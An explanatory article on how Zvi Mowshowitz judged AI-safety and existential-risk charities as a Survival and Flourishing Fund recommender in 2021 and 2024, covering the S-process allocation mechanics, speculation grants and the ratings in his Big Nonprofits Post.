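# How Zvi Mowshowitz chose and judged organizations in The Big Nonprofits Post

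## The 2021 funding round and how the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money

Zvi Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which covered Covid at length in 2021 and now mostly covers artificial intelligence. Anonymous donors support him to write full time. He also runs Balsa Research, a small nonprofit that advocates repealing the Jones Act (a law restricting shipping between American ports), and sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality. In November 2024 he published *The Big Nonprofits Post*, an annotated list of charities he thought readers should consider giving to, most of them working on the danger advanced AI poses to human survival. He published a second edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, in November 2025. Both lists grew out of his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where he helped decide who should receive millions of dollars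 in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

### The fund and its funders

Charities apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for grants, a panel of evaluators called recommenders judges the applications, and a few wealthy donors pay for the grants. The largest donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists two others for the second half of 2021, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation. The grants in that announcement total $9.6 million, about $8.9 million of it from Tallinn. The total was within the $8 million to $12 million forecast in SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021). SFF has grown since then, and the grants site Granted AI gives an estimate of $20 million to $40 million for the 2026 rounds.

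According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn relies on recommenders instead of choosing the grants himself in large part for social reasons. A rich person who personally decides where the money goes has to wonder whether everyone he talks to is fundraising, which is bad for friendships and for getting honest information. If recommenders decide, Tallinn can truthfully tell people that he doesn't make the decision.

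The separation is only partial. Tallinn chooses the candidates for the panel and settles the final group using a mix of rules of thumb and chance. He and the other funders decide how much money each recommender controls. In 2021 they could also adjust the final amounts and make grants that were not endorsed through the process. Tallinn mostly hands over the choice between charities, which is the part people would lobby him about.

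### The S-process

SFF calls its procedure the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Each recommender starts by writing down a marginal value function for every applicant, which estimates how much good the next dollar would do given what the charity already has. The value usually falls as the charity gets more money, because the first $50,000 might pay for a researcher it can't operate without and the tenth $50,000 for something much less important.

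The funders similarly state how much they value giving further money to each recommender, and these valuations set the recommenders' budgets. In 2021 the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, excluding money returned to the funders. Recommenders didn't know their budgets in advance, so they needed valuations that would make sense whether their budgets were small or large. The term "simulation" comes from the software's ability to run through many possible divisions of the money.

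The 2021 recommenders held four meetings, each lasting hours. They also read applications, called applicants and argued with each other one to one. The software highlighted the charities they disagreed about most as candidates for discussion. The recommenders kept revising their numbers until the end of the last meeting.

The software then allocates the money by cycling through the recommenders. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant with the highest current value on their own list, counting everything the applicant has already received from anyone.

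In an invented example, recommenders A and B control $3,000 each, and A goes first. There are three charities, X, Y and Z.

- A values X at 10 until X has received $2,000 and at 4 after that, values Y at 6 until it has received $2,000, and values Z at 0.
- B values Z at 9 until Z has received $1,000 and at 2 after that, values X at 5 until it has received $3,000 and at 1 after that, and values Y at 3 until it has received $2,000.

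| Turn | Recommender | Values at that moment | $1,000 goes to | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X 10, Y 6, Z 0 | X | X $1,000 |
| 2 | B | Z 9, X 5, Y 3 | Z | X $1,000, Z $1,000 |
| 3 | A | X 10, Y 6, Z 0 | X | X $2,000, Z $1,000 |
| 4 | B | X 5, Y 3, Z 2 | X | X $3,000, Z $1,000 |
| 5 | A | Y 6, X 4, Z 0 | Y | X $3,000, Y $1,000, Z $1,000 |
| 6 | B | Y 3, Z 2, X 1 | Y | X $3,000, Y $2,000, Z $1,000 |

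A thinks Z is worthless, but that doesn't reduce Z's funding. The first $1,000 to Y and the first $1,000 to Z have the same average value across the two recommenders, 4.5. But B starts with Z at the top of the list and neither recommender starts with Y there, so Z gets its money on the second turn and Y gets none until the fifth. If A and B had controlled $2,000 each, Y would have received nothing, even though both of them like it.

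The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends its system to generally favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund over applicants that everyone is excited to fund, and it warned readers not to take the 2021 grants as the panel's average opinion. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) concluded that what mostly matters for applicants is "finding a champion or champions that value you highly."

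In the first round of 2021, the one before Mowshowitz's, any recommender could veto the panel's public endorsement of a grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). This was a modest check on recommenders who were alone in favoring a grant. The funders could still pay for a vetoed grant, but it would not appear on the round's list. SFF's announcement for the second round does not mention this veto.

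Conflicts of interest limit who can champion an applicant. Recommenders declare their ties to applicants, and the panel votes on whether each tie counts as a conflict. A conflicted recommender may answer questions about the applicant but may not join the discussion or fund it. Mowshowitz recused himself from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, where he publishes and has close friends. One recusal does little harm to an applicant because any other recommender can fund it, and Lightcone still received $880,000.

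### The 2021 round

Six people served as recommenders in the second half of 2021. Three made their names public: Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Beth Barnes, and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone. Three years later, Mowshowitz recalled that he hadn't seen many great opportunities and could give out as much money as he found good uses for.

Mowshowitz was blunter in his account from the time. He thought there was too much money for the few known good places to put it. The software included a pretend charity called "hold", and a recommender who valued "hold" highly was advising the funders to keep the money for a later round. Mowshowitz believed that any one of the six recommenders, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it because the software combined everything that any of them thought worthwhile.

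Suppose that B, in the example above, had valued holding a dollar at 4. B would still have funded Z and X, but would have returned the last $1,000 instead of giving it to Y at 3. An applicant needs a champion who ranks it near the top when money is scarce, but only one recommender who thinks it better than "hold" when money is as plentiful as it was in 2021. Mowshowitz described the test as mostly pass or fail. Real enthusiasm brought in more money, but how much an applicant seemed able to spend could easily affect the amount more.

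The EA Infrastructure Fund is a regranter, meaning it passes donations on to others, and Mowshowitz strongly dislikes giving grants to organizations that will use the money to make grants. At one meeting he asked a question about the fund, and the answer clarified things for another recommender, who then funded it heavily. The fund received $699,000. Mowshowitz thought this was too much, but also that the process had worked as it was supposed to. He conceded that he might be wrong on the merits, since funding individuals is good if done well.

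"EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. SFF has no formal connection to it, and Mowshowitz does not count himself a member. He complained that the movement had nonetheless largely captured the round. He said its reputations, relationships and ways of framing problems shaped the decisions, and that most of the money went to organizations with explicit EA branding. Mowshowitz is a critic of the movement, but SFF's own list supports his claim about where the money went. Charities with "Effective Altruism" in their legal names received $4.81 million of the $9.6 million, just over half. Adding Lightcone, as Mowshowitz did, brings the share to about 59%. Some of those charities were only receiving money on behalf of projects they hosted, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the figures confirm the branding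 but don't show how much the movement influenced the panel's judgment.

The 2021 write-up also included Mowshowitz's thoughts on individual applicants, but he later explained that its main purposes were to share a perspective on the process and to encourage more organizations to apply. It contains the beginnings of his later lists, but its most useful part for understanding them is the analysis of what the process rewards.

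### What the process rewarded

Mowshowitz gave applicants ten pieces of advice, warning that they were what would get applicants funded, not what he wished applicants would do. The first was to apply at all, because applying took little effort, grants were large, and recommenders were looking for things to fund.

The second was to ask for lots of money, partly for a mathematical reason. In 2021 a recommender described each applicant with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which further dollars were useless, and the curvature of the line between them. By default the line was straight. If the first dollar is worth *v* and dollars stop being useful after *L*, a charity that has received *x* dollars gets *v*(1 − *x*/*L*) of value from the next one. A recommender who stops giving once the value drops to half of *v* will give *L*/2.

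Now take a charity that can really use $200,000 and nothing more. If it says so, *L* is $200,000 and this recommender gives it $100,000. If it comes up with a story about what it would do with $400,000, even one as thin as not having to raise money next year, it gets the full $200,000. Recommenders could fight this by changing the curvature, and they knew about the problem, but Mowshowitz thought they came nowhere close to fully correcting for it. A large request also works as an anchor, as it would in any negotiation. (By 2024 SFF had replaced the three numbers with a more flexible scheme that removed much of the distortion.)

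The applicant does need a credible case that it could spend the money. Once it receives a grant, it has a reason to spend it, because unspent money makes the next grant harder to raise and past spending can be used to justify more. Mowshowitz worried that this pushed organizations to grow too large to maintain high quality, and gave them little reason to stay small or to close when their job was done.

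Most of Mowshowitz's remaining advice concerns how an application looks to a busy stranger. It should be legible, meaning that an outside funder can easily understand and justify it, and its story of impact should fit a familiar category. His mocking example was a plan to write AI policy papers observing that safe actions are good and unsafe ones are cheaper, which recommenders would tend to accept as doing something. Plans to gain "influence" had also come to count as legible, although he doubted that influence reliably led to results. He also advised applicants to seem competent, share the funders' goals, and avoid salient potential harms and associations that make people uncomfortable. His tenth item was "Don't be caught lying," and he recommended associating with insiders, though not so closely as to create a conflict of interest.

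This list is somewhat at odds with a system built to reward excitement, because it describes an applicant with nothing wrong with it. Mowshowitz likewise said that the recommenders' questions worked as a series of filters. He blamed the surplus of money, since there is little point in ranking the applicants who pass when there is enough to fund them all. The discussions probably contributed too. He noted that even a vague sentence doubting an applicant's competence could hurt it badly, and in a discussion all the potential champions hear that doubt at once. He thought the result was too much caution, because many of the projects most worth trying will probably fail.

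Publishing the advice made the process easier to game. Mowshowitz argued that secrecy would have been worse, because only insiders would have worked out the rules. This seems right, but he encountered the drawback himself in 2024, when many applications followed the advice closely.

### Replies from readers

The most substantial objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the write-up also appeared, was made on behalf of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Its $979,000 was the third-largest total in the round. Mowshowitz had relayed a complaint that ALLFED collected a range of estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war, averaged them, and kept using the average for later years, even after someone pointed out the mistake.

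Invented numbers can illustrate the mistake, if it was one. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, which averages to 1.55%. Fifty years of peace would be much less surprising at the lower figure, so after fifty such years the estimate should fall to about 0.64%, and anyone still using 1.55% has ignored the evidence.

ALLFED replied that it relied on a more careful study of accidental war between the United States and Russia that already accounted for the lack of past launches, so adjusting for it again would count the same evidence twice. ALLFED added that the study left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, which would raise the risk, and that its overall conclusion held unless three to five of the most important assumptions all turned out badly.

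Those are decent answers about the past, but they don't resolve the complaint about future years, which ALLFED in effect accepted. Mowshowitz reported in a postscript to his write-up that ALLFED had revised its model to include the years without a nuclear war since the study's data ended, and had lowered the yearly risk further for the years ahead. It left out the offsetting corrections for other kinds of war to avoid overstating its case. With the revised numbers, ALLFED still found work on emergency food supplies highly competitive with work on AI safety.

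## The 2024 funding round and judging more than 100 charities in limited time

When Mowshowitz served as a recommender again in 2024, he had the opposite problem from 2021. There were more than twice as many applications, they were consistently better, and nearly every applicant wanted to grow. He had to evaluate well over 100 charities in the same amount of time as before, and on the order of $1 million depended on his decisions alone.

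Twelve recommenders took part, with six on a main track, three on a fairness track and three, including Mowshowitz, on a freedom track. Each track held three or four three-hour meetings. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder. According to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute $5 million to $15 million, but the recommendations came to $19.01 million. The freedom track accounted for $3.29 million of this, or about $1.1 million per recommender, which fits Mowshowitz's figure.

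SFF also added a simulated recommender, which directed $1.69 million based on the average of the twelve real recommenders' valuations. This gave recommenders a reason to rate every applicant with some care, including those they didn't intend to fund themselves.

### The speculation-grant filter

Speculation grants are fast grants that a separate group can make without waiting for the main round. They began in 2022, when about 20 volunteers had roughly $4 million between them, according to the *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2024 SFF made them the normal way into the main round. Every applicant had to request one, and those that got at least $10,000 entered the round. Recommenders could look at the other applicants but didn't have to.

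The grant works as an advance. If a charity gets $50,000 early and is then recommended for $200,000 in the main round, it receives another $150,000. If it is recommended for only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000. The two groups sometimes disagreed sharply. A laboratory at the Australian National University got $480,000 in speculation grants, but the main-round group thought it should have $32,000.

Disagreements like this affect how much the grantmaker can give away next time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and grants $50,000 to a charity. The recommenders later judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had done as much good as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has chosen to pay back three times that amount, so Alice gets $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If the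 recommenders had thought the grant worthless, she would have had $150,000 left.

Mowshowitz made speculation grants himself, so he could see the applications that failed as well as those that passed. He thought the filter was strong and greatly raised the average quality of the main round. Often a speculation grant did little more than get an organization into that round. Of the 80 organizations on SFF's list of recommendations, 21 had received exactly $10,000.

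### Serving on the freedom track

SFF created the two special tracks because it thought values championed mainly by the left or the right were hard to represent through consensus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) lists among the freedom track's goals protecting free speech, privacy and property, and letting self-governing territories try different ways of regulating technology. All three tracks considered every eligible application.

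Mowshowitz asked in the first session how much weight to give freedom, and the answer was some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. He found this hard to apply. Preventing extinction could count as protecting freedom, since dead people have none, but the round was already addressing extinction. Leaving AI alone now might lead to much harsher controls later, so light regulation now could be the pro-freedom choice. The Chinese Communist Party is very bad for freedom, but he wasn't sure whether that made "beating China" a pro-freedom cause.

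Few applications made a strong case on freedom. Mowshowitz raised his ratings of those that did by enough to affect the grants, and otherwise funded what seemed best. One beneficiary was Psychosecurity Ethics, a project to hold summits on AI, civil liberties and psychological manipulation. Its entire $38,000 came from the freedom track.

The track also cut him off from most of his colleagues. He could compare notes with five other recommenders in 2021 but only two in 2024, which made it hard to divide up the work just when there was much more of it.

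### Triage

Mowshowitz compared judging the charities to blitz chess. He read most applications once, looked at some of the links and documents, decided the charity was very unlikely to meet his bar, and rated it accordingly. If a charity looked more promising, he might email people who knew the work or arrange a call. Even in the best cases, he mostly spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone and seldom more than that on further research, apart from the group discussions. He also used the AI model Claude, but it gave him limited help.

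Mowshowitz looked for applications that quickly made him think "shut up and take my money." He knew his budget would run out before he had funded everything at that level, so he had little reason to work out whether another charity was good or merely decent, since he would fund neither. This was a sensible way to use limited time, but it put charities whose merits take longer to see at a disadvantage. He apologized to the applicants he might have funded with more time.

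In 2021, Mowshowitz went back and forth several times with ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after a nuclear war, about his doubts. In 2024, he decided that he wouldn't learn more without spending a lot of time, which he didn't have, so he left both the old concerns and the old case for funding it unchanged.

Recommenders were still short of time after the 2024 round. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from the 2026 round complains that SFF required much more than the 30 hours of work it had promised, and recalls not reading any application in full. SFF replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. Reading 120 applications at 15 minutes each would take all 30 hours, leaving no time for calls, meetings or reconsidering judgments.

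### Signals that are hard to fake

Mowshowitz was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake. It could be someone he trusted who worked on the project or vouched for it. It could also be a big accomplishment or excellent work that he could verify, often personally.

One such signal can be more informative than a long application. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one applicant in ten is outstanding. If 90% of the outstanding applicants and 60% of the others write a polished application, seeing one raises the chance that an applicant is outstanding from 10% to about 14%. If a trusted friend would vouch for 60% of the outstanding applicants and 3% of the others, the friend's endorsement alone raises that chance from 10% to about 69%. Polish was probably even less informative than usual in 2024, because so many applicants had learned what recommenders wanted to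 read.

The AI Futures Project makes forecasts about AI. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and given up what looked like most of his net worth to keep his right to speak about the company. That sacrifice is excellent evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that the project's forecasts will be good. Mowshowitz thought the project's application was the clearest "shut up and take my money" case of all, even before he tried its wargame. The freedom track recommended $352,000 for it, about five times as much as the main track did.

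Most endorsements require less of the endorser than that, so Mowshowitz gave them less weight. He included AI Safety Cape Town in his published list on the strong endorsement of one person whose opinion he valued, but gave it his lowest confidence rating. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, got a medium rating. It had several named endorsers, and a trusted source with experience in the UK government also spoke well of it.

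### Insiders and outsiders

Relying on trusted people favors applicants who know them. Mowshowitz asked whether this created an insider-outsider problem and answered, "Oh, hell yes." He tried to correct for the bias as much as he could, but knew this probably wasn't enough. He still told outsiders to apply, since applying took so little effort compared with what they might get.

The correction probably could not have done much. In the example above, outstanding and mediocre outsiders whom the friend has never met both stay at about 14%, so a bonus for all outsiders raises both equally. A small bonus achieves nothing because the money runs out long before the middle of the ranking, and a bonus large enough to get outsiders funded would mostly go to weak applicants. More information would help, but either the outsider needs to have work that a recommender can check quickly, or someone has to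 spend time investigating them.

The speculation-grant filter has some of the same bias. By February 2025 about 40 people were making these grants, and those who had made their names public included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Oliver Habryka and Mowshowitz, all well known in the community around LessWrong. Together they know more applicants than the twelve recommenders, but their budgets grow when the recommenders like their choices, which gives them a reason to pick what the recommenders already like.

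Choosing different evaluators probably helps outsiders more than asking the same ones to correct themselves. The fairness track recommended $2.26 million, about $1.87 million of it for eight organizations with no speculation grant on SFF's list, including university groups at Brown, Berkeley and Vanderbilt. The fairness recommenders must have looked beyond the applications that had passed the filter, as they were allowed to, though this doesn't show whether they chose well.

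### Applicants who had read the 2021 advice

Many of the 2024 applications matched the advice Mowshowitz had published in 2021, and many asked for far more money than the charity had ever spent. He did not regret publishing the advice, but he had to adjust for it.

He went through the applications once only to judge whether each charity had asked for a reasonable amount. He tried to reward modest requests and give no credit for aggressive ones. He considered whether the charity wanted SFF to provide all of its funding or only part, how long the money was meant to last, and whether the charity planned to grow faster than is usually wise. Applicants could learn to game this too, but a modest request is harder to fake than a legible story, because a charity that asks for less gives up some chance of a bigger grant.

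SFF's new way of stating valuations also helped. In 2021, valuations were straight lines by default, so a recommender who thought a charity should get exactly $100,000 could easily give it too little or far too much, depending on the size of its request. In 2024, recommenders could join several straight lines together. The same recommender could then put a high value on the first $100,000 and almost none on anything beyond it, so their grant would stop at about $100,000 however much the charity asked for.

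This removes the distortion only when a recommender draws the right curve. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for somewhat more than necessary was still worthwhile on average, though much less so than in 2021. Asking for more also "actively backfired" with at least one recommender.

### Leaving legible work to other funders

Several good organizations wanted more than a single recommender's entire budget, and a few wanted a large share of the whole round. Mowshowitz gave higher ratings to charities he thought the other funders would find hard to understand and justify. When a charity could make a strong case elsewhere, he lowered the value he assigned to a large grant but kept some value on a small one to show his endorsement.

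His main example was Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. He thought its work was great, but so did everyone else, including funders outside the usual circle, and its budget was rapidly outgrowing SFF's. His other example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, which had turned largely to advocating an international agreement to halt AI progress. He wanted people to support it, but it needed more money than he had to give, and its cause was by then very easy for others to understand.

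The table gives SFF's recommendations for these two and some other organizations. "Average" is the simulated recommender, and the small discrepancy for ALLFED is due to rounding.

| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $166,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $36,000 | $204,000 |
| MIRI | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $0 | $54,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $639,000 |
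| AI Futures Project | $71,000 | $352,000 | $0 | $82,000 | $505,000 |
| Topos Institute | $0 | $213,000 | $0 | $0 | $213,000 |
| Eisenstat Research | $0 | $103,000 | $0 | $0 | $103,000 |
| ALLFED | $0 | $65,000 | $0 | $49,000 | $113,000 |

Mowshowitz was right about METR, which received major funding from elsewhere before he published his list. The list gave its funding need as "None Whatsoever." The other recommenders didn't want to give it much more either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates that METR would have received nothing from an extra $5 million and $120,000 from an extra $10 million. Mowshowitz was also right that others would pay to train new researchers, which was part of the reason he had marked that work down. MATS, which trains new researchers, received nothing from the freedom track and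 $639,000 from the main one.

MIRI received nothing from the main track, but Mowshowitz still listed it among the organizations that could probably make good use of more than $2 million. A famous charity may go unfunded if every funder assumes it can find money elsewhere.

The preference for work that others can't assess also makes the insider problem worse, because a recommender with no time to investigate such work has to take someone's word for it. Mowshowitz saw plenty of signs that the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which seeks a mathematical basis for ethics, was "rather bonkers," but people he trusted strongly endorsed it. It received $260,000 in speculation grants. Of the three tracks, only the freedom track's recommenders considered it worth funding, at $53,000.

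### Salaries, long shots and short timelines

Other recommenders worried that some applicants paid too much. Mowshowitz saw the point, since two similar projects are better than one for the same money, but he worried more that charities paid too little to attract the best people or let them work at full productivity. This applies especially to AI, where most of the staff could earn far more at AI companies. Anyone who cared mainly about money would already have left, but people can only take so large a pay cut. His example was the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who was living so cheaply that his work suffered considerably. Gwern quickly found support once this became known. His case shows that underpaying can be wasteful, but it is weak evidence about the salaries the other recommenders were questioning.

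He also thought funders took too few risks. Many of the best projects will probably achieve nothing but might achieve something enormous, and it is hard to fund abstract mathematics on those terms. It gets harder when a project needs more money and has to be justified by its track record. Success doesn't fully make up for this, because a charity that already has all the funding it can use gains little from a spectacular result. Retrospective funding, which pays people afterwards for big successes, would address this, but he had found little enthusiasm for it on the necessary scale.

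The freedom track funded long shots that the main track passed over, including the Topos Institute and Sam Eisenstat. The Topos Institute does mathematics that might help with controlling AI. Mowshowitz expected this work to amount to nothing, but saw a high upside if it succeeded. Eisenstat works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how reasoning agents work. The published figures combine the track's three recommenders, so they don't show how much of this money came from Mowshowitz's recommendations.

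In 2021 Mowshowitz was comfortable holding money back for better opportunities. By 2024 he thought that AI as capable as humans, and then far more capable, might arrive scarily soon, and that even if it didn't, the main choices about regulation and many technical ones would soon be settled. He therefore thought that money spent later would do much less good, and that donors in the field should spend much more aggressively. Taken alone, this argument counts against research that takes many years to produce results. Mowshowitz gave such research less emphasis than in 2021 but kept funding it, because he was unsure how much time was left and thought another dollar for it could still do a great deal of good.

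## The 2024 post and its criteria

In his account of the 2024 round, Mowshowitz said that a second post would cover the charities and be "purely positive." If he didn't have enough helpful things to say about a charity, or thought it wouldn't want to appear, he would leave it out without comment. He had tried to contact everyone involved, and he gave applicants a week to opt out or send new information. *The Big Nonprofits Post* followed with 74 entries, grouped by type of work.

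### How an organization got onto the list

Most entries were for applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A few were not, including Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's program of small grants to individuals, which Mowshowitz added as a bonus. Most SFF applicants didn't make the list, even though they had passed some selection before reaching him.

An organization could be missing from the post because Mowshowitz thought it a poor choice, but also for reasons unrelated to its quality. It might not have applied, leaving him with little or no knowledge of it. He might also have lacked time for it, and he was sure he would have added some others with more time. Several organizations asked him to drop entries he had already written, and he promised to remove any others that objected, no questions asked. He didn't intend absence as criticism, though he added "I know how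 Bayesian evidence works," conceding that readers could still learn something from it.

Donors can't learn much from an organization's absence from the list. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the organizations a donor is considering are good picks, and the list includes 40% of the good ones and 5% of the poor ones. Being on the list raises the chance that an organization is good from 50% to about 89%, but being absent lowers it only to about 39%, because most good organizations are absent too.

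Absence from the list is stronger evidence against an organization if Mowshowitz is known to have looked at it. If 80% of the good organizations he examined made the list, one that is missing has only about a 17% chance of being good. A donor can sometimes tell from SFF's published recommendations that an organization at least reached him, but can't tell whether he rejected it or it asked to be left out.

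### The two ratings

Each entry has a Confidence Level. High means Mowshowitz had enough information to be confident that the organization was "at least a good pick." Medium and low mean he was less sure, and that readers should do more of their own research.

The rating doesn't measure how much good a donation would do. Mowshowitz gave the Topos Institute a high rating, even though its mathematics was a long shot, because he was sure that its staff could do the work and that someone should let them try. He gave ALLFED a medium rating, although he thought that having a food supply ready for after a nuclear war "could be everything."

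A high rating didn't imply a thorough investigation. Mowshowitz gave one to Intelligence Rising, which runs a game about AI scenarios for decision makers, although he had never played the game. He had read the rules, heard good reports and played Kokotajlo's similar game. A low rating could mean only that he hadn't checked enough. He confirmed that Transluce, a new AI research organization, had a credible team, but its plans were far larger than SFF could fund, and he hadn't done the investigation that funding on that scale requires.

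In practice the rating also reflects whether he agrees with the approach. Atlas Computing works on "guaranteed safe AI," which aims for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. He gave it a low rating because he couldn't see how the plan could work. Topos is also a long shot, but the kind he believes in. He says readers who are more hopeful about guaranteed safe AI should move Atlas up.

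Mowshowitz said that even low confidence was "still high praise," since most applicants didn't appear in the post. This is hard to reconcile with his entry on the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which recruits students to work on existential risks. He wrote that Stanford was an expensive place to do this and shouldn't need extra money, and that he was "not high on them." His strongest endorsement was that giving to the initiative was better than giving unrestricted money to your old university.

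The other rating, Funding Needed, has three main levels:

- **Low:** less than about $250,000 would probably fund the organization fully.
- **Medium:** full funding would plausibly take between about $250,000 and about $2 million.
- **High:** the organization could probably make good use of more than about $2 million.

These levels describe how much money an organization could use, so a charity that will close next month without $50,000 counts as low. Because so many applicants wanted to double their staff, Mowshowitz reserved the high level for organizations he was confident could absorb more money as they expanded. He warned that the figures might soon be out of date and told large donors to check with the organization first.

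The table counts the entries by both ratings. It treats one entry that he marked "Small" as low.

| Funding Needed | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Low | 6 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Medium | 17 | 14 | 13 | 44 |
| High | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 33 | 20 | 21 | 74 |

Almost half of the entries are rated high confidence, so that rating alone doesn't narrow the choice much. It can mislead a donor who ignores the other rating. For example, METR is rated high confidence but had no use for the money. Mowshowitz also bolded the organizations he was most confident about for straightforward, modest donations.

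### How much leaders mattered

Every entry names a leader, but none gives the leader a score. Mowshowitz included the names because some readers would recognize them, and because the organizations' own names are so confusing that readers needed a way to check they had the right one. He admitted that the person named was sometimes whoever handled fundraising.

Mowshowitz's own list shows this confusion over names. It has entries for "Safer AI" and "Safer AI Forum," but the second is called the Safe AI Forum. He also first listed the AI Futures Project, by mistake, as "The Scenario Project." A reader who wanted to donate couldn't find an organization by that name online, but could still ask about it as Daniel Kokotajlo's project.

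Several verdicts nevertheless depend on Mowshowitz's trust in a person. Palisade Research demonstrates what AI systems can do, to inform decision makers. Mowshowitz thought this approach deserved more study because people in national security respond best to concrete examples, and he was confident that Jeffrey Ladish was a good person to do it. With the AI Futures Project, he went further and deferred to Kokotajlo on strategy. He wasn't sure he would have chosen forecasting in Kokotajlo's place, but he wanted to back the choice of someone who had given up so much to speak freely.

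Safer AI, which works on safety standards and European AI policy, is the clearest case of a rating that depended heavily on an organization's leader. Mowshowitz had known its leader, Simeon Campos, for some time. He thought Campos knew the subject and spoke truth to power, and he had private knowledge of some of Campos's work behind the scenes. He gave Safer AI high confidence in 2024. When Campos was stepping down a year later, Mowshowitz cut the rating to low and said the organization would need a fresh evaluation. The lower rating wasn't a criticism of Campos's successor.

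Mowshowitz relied most on trust in people when judging policy work, where he found it very hard to tell what was effective. He thought most think tanks were largely a waste of money, even for donors who shared their goals, so he looked for people who had already built connections and used them to get results.

Mowshowitz's confidence in an organization didn't always follow from his respect for its leader. He respected Peter Wildeford, who ran the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a lot, but gave the institute medium confidence because he had less evidence of its impact than he had for similar groups. He gave high confidence to the Center for AI Policy, a small group lobbying Congress, without commenting on its leader in the entry. His main reason was a model bill that he had reviewed in depth. He seems to have used leaders as evidence about work he couldn't inspect, and to have relied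 on them less when he had something to read.

### Talent funnels and the shortage of managers

A talent funnel recruits or trains people for a field instead of doing the field's work directly. Mowshowitz lists 15 entries as talent funnels and rates eight of them low confidence, compared with 13 of the other 59 entries.

Mowshowitz argued that the field already had many good organizations without enough money, so it made little sense to pay for more people to join them. He thought there were enough talented people but too few ways to put them to use. In 2021, when money was plentiful, he had taken the opposite view and sought out and funded the Indian branch of Emergent Ventures.

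Suppose a hypothetical field has $10 million and each researcher costs $200,000 a year. It can employ 50 people, and 70 capable people want the jobs. Spending $1 million on training leaves enough for 45 jobs and increases the number of capable applicants. The training raises the field's total output that year only if the newcomers raise the average researcher's output by more than about 11%.

Mowshowitz made an exception for leaders and managers, who he thought were in short supply in charities, startups and probably everywhere else. He would have been very interested in a program that trained them specifically, and he told readers considering such roles that they might do more good there than they expected. He formed this impression by talking to and reading about many organizations, and gave no figures for it. It fits the rest of his argument, because an organization with money and willing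 recruits still needs someone to direct them.

The weak point is that a funder mostly sees organizations asking for money, so money will tend to look like what is missing. If donors had funded every applicant that wanted to double its staff, good researchers might quickly have become scarce. Training also takes time, so its value depends on how much money the field will have later. Mowshowitz conceded that developing talent often has high returns and that people could reasonably disagree with him.

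He was more favorable to programs whose graduates wouldn't compete for the same charitable money. The Center for Law and AI Risk pays small stipends to academics who start working on AI safety. Universities already pay most of these academics' salaries and might continue to. He gave the center high confidence. The Talos Network places fellows in policy organizations and was exploring placements in bodies such as the European Commission. He gave it medium confidence and said he would be more excited if he became more convinced that its fellows would reach meaningful government posts. He would have started with AI Safety Camp, where participants learn by working on a concrete project, because everyone spoke well of it and it was cheap.

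### Advice to donors

Mowshowitz told readers to decide for themselves which causes matter and which strategies work, rather than defer to him or anyone else. He wanted them to give according to their own theory of impact, meaning their account of how an organization's activities would bring about the change they want. This matters most in policy, where a donation to a group with the wrong goal can do harm by helping the group achieve that goal.

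He applied this to PauseAI, which campaigns and protests for a halt to AI development. He thought an outright pause was nowhere near the best available policy, but that people who believe in one should say so, even though some wanted them to keep quiet so as not to make everyone worried about AI look foolish. He advised readers to be excited about funding PauseAI if they agreed with it and to look elsewhere if they didn't. He recommended MIRI on the same condition, since it too was campaigning for a halt. He likewise suggested that readers who doubt AI will transform the world soon consider the Charter Cities Institute, which was trying to build a new city in Africa, or ALLFED.

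This makes the recommendations conditional, which is honest but gives little guidance to donors who have no settled view of AI policy. Mowshowitz's partial answer was that large donors should investigate properly, while small donors should do only as much research as the donation justifies, especially if they would otherwise never give. He thought small donors could also reasonably leave the choice to a regranter.

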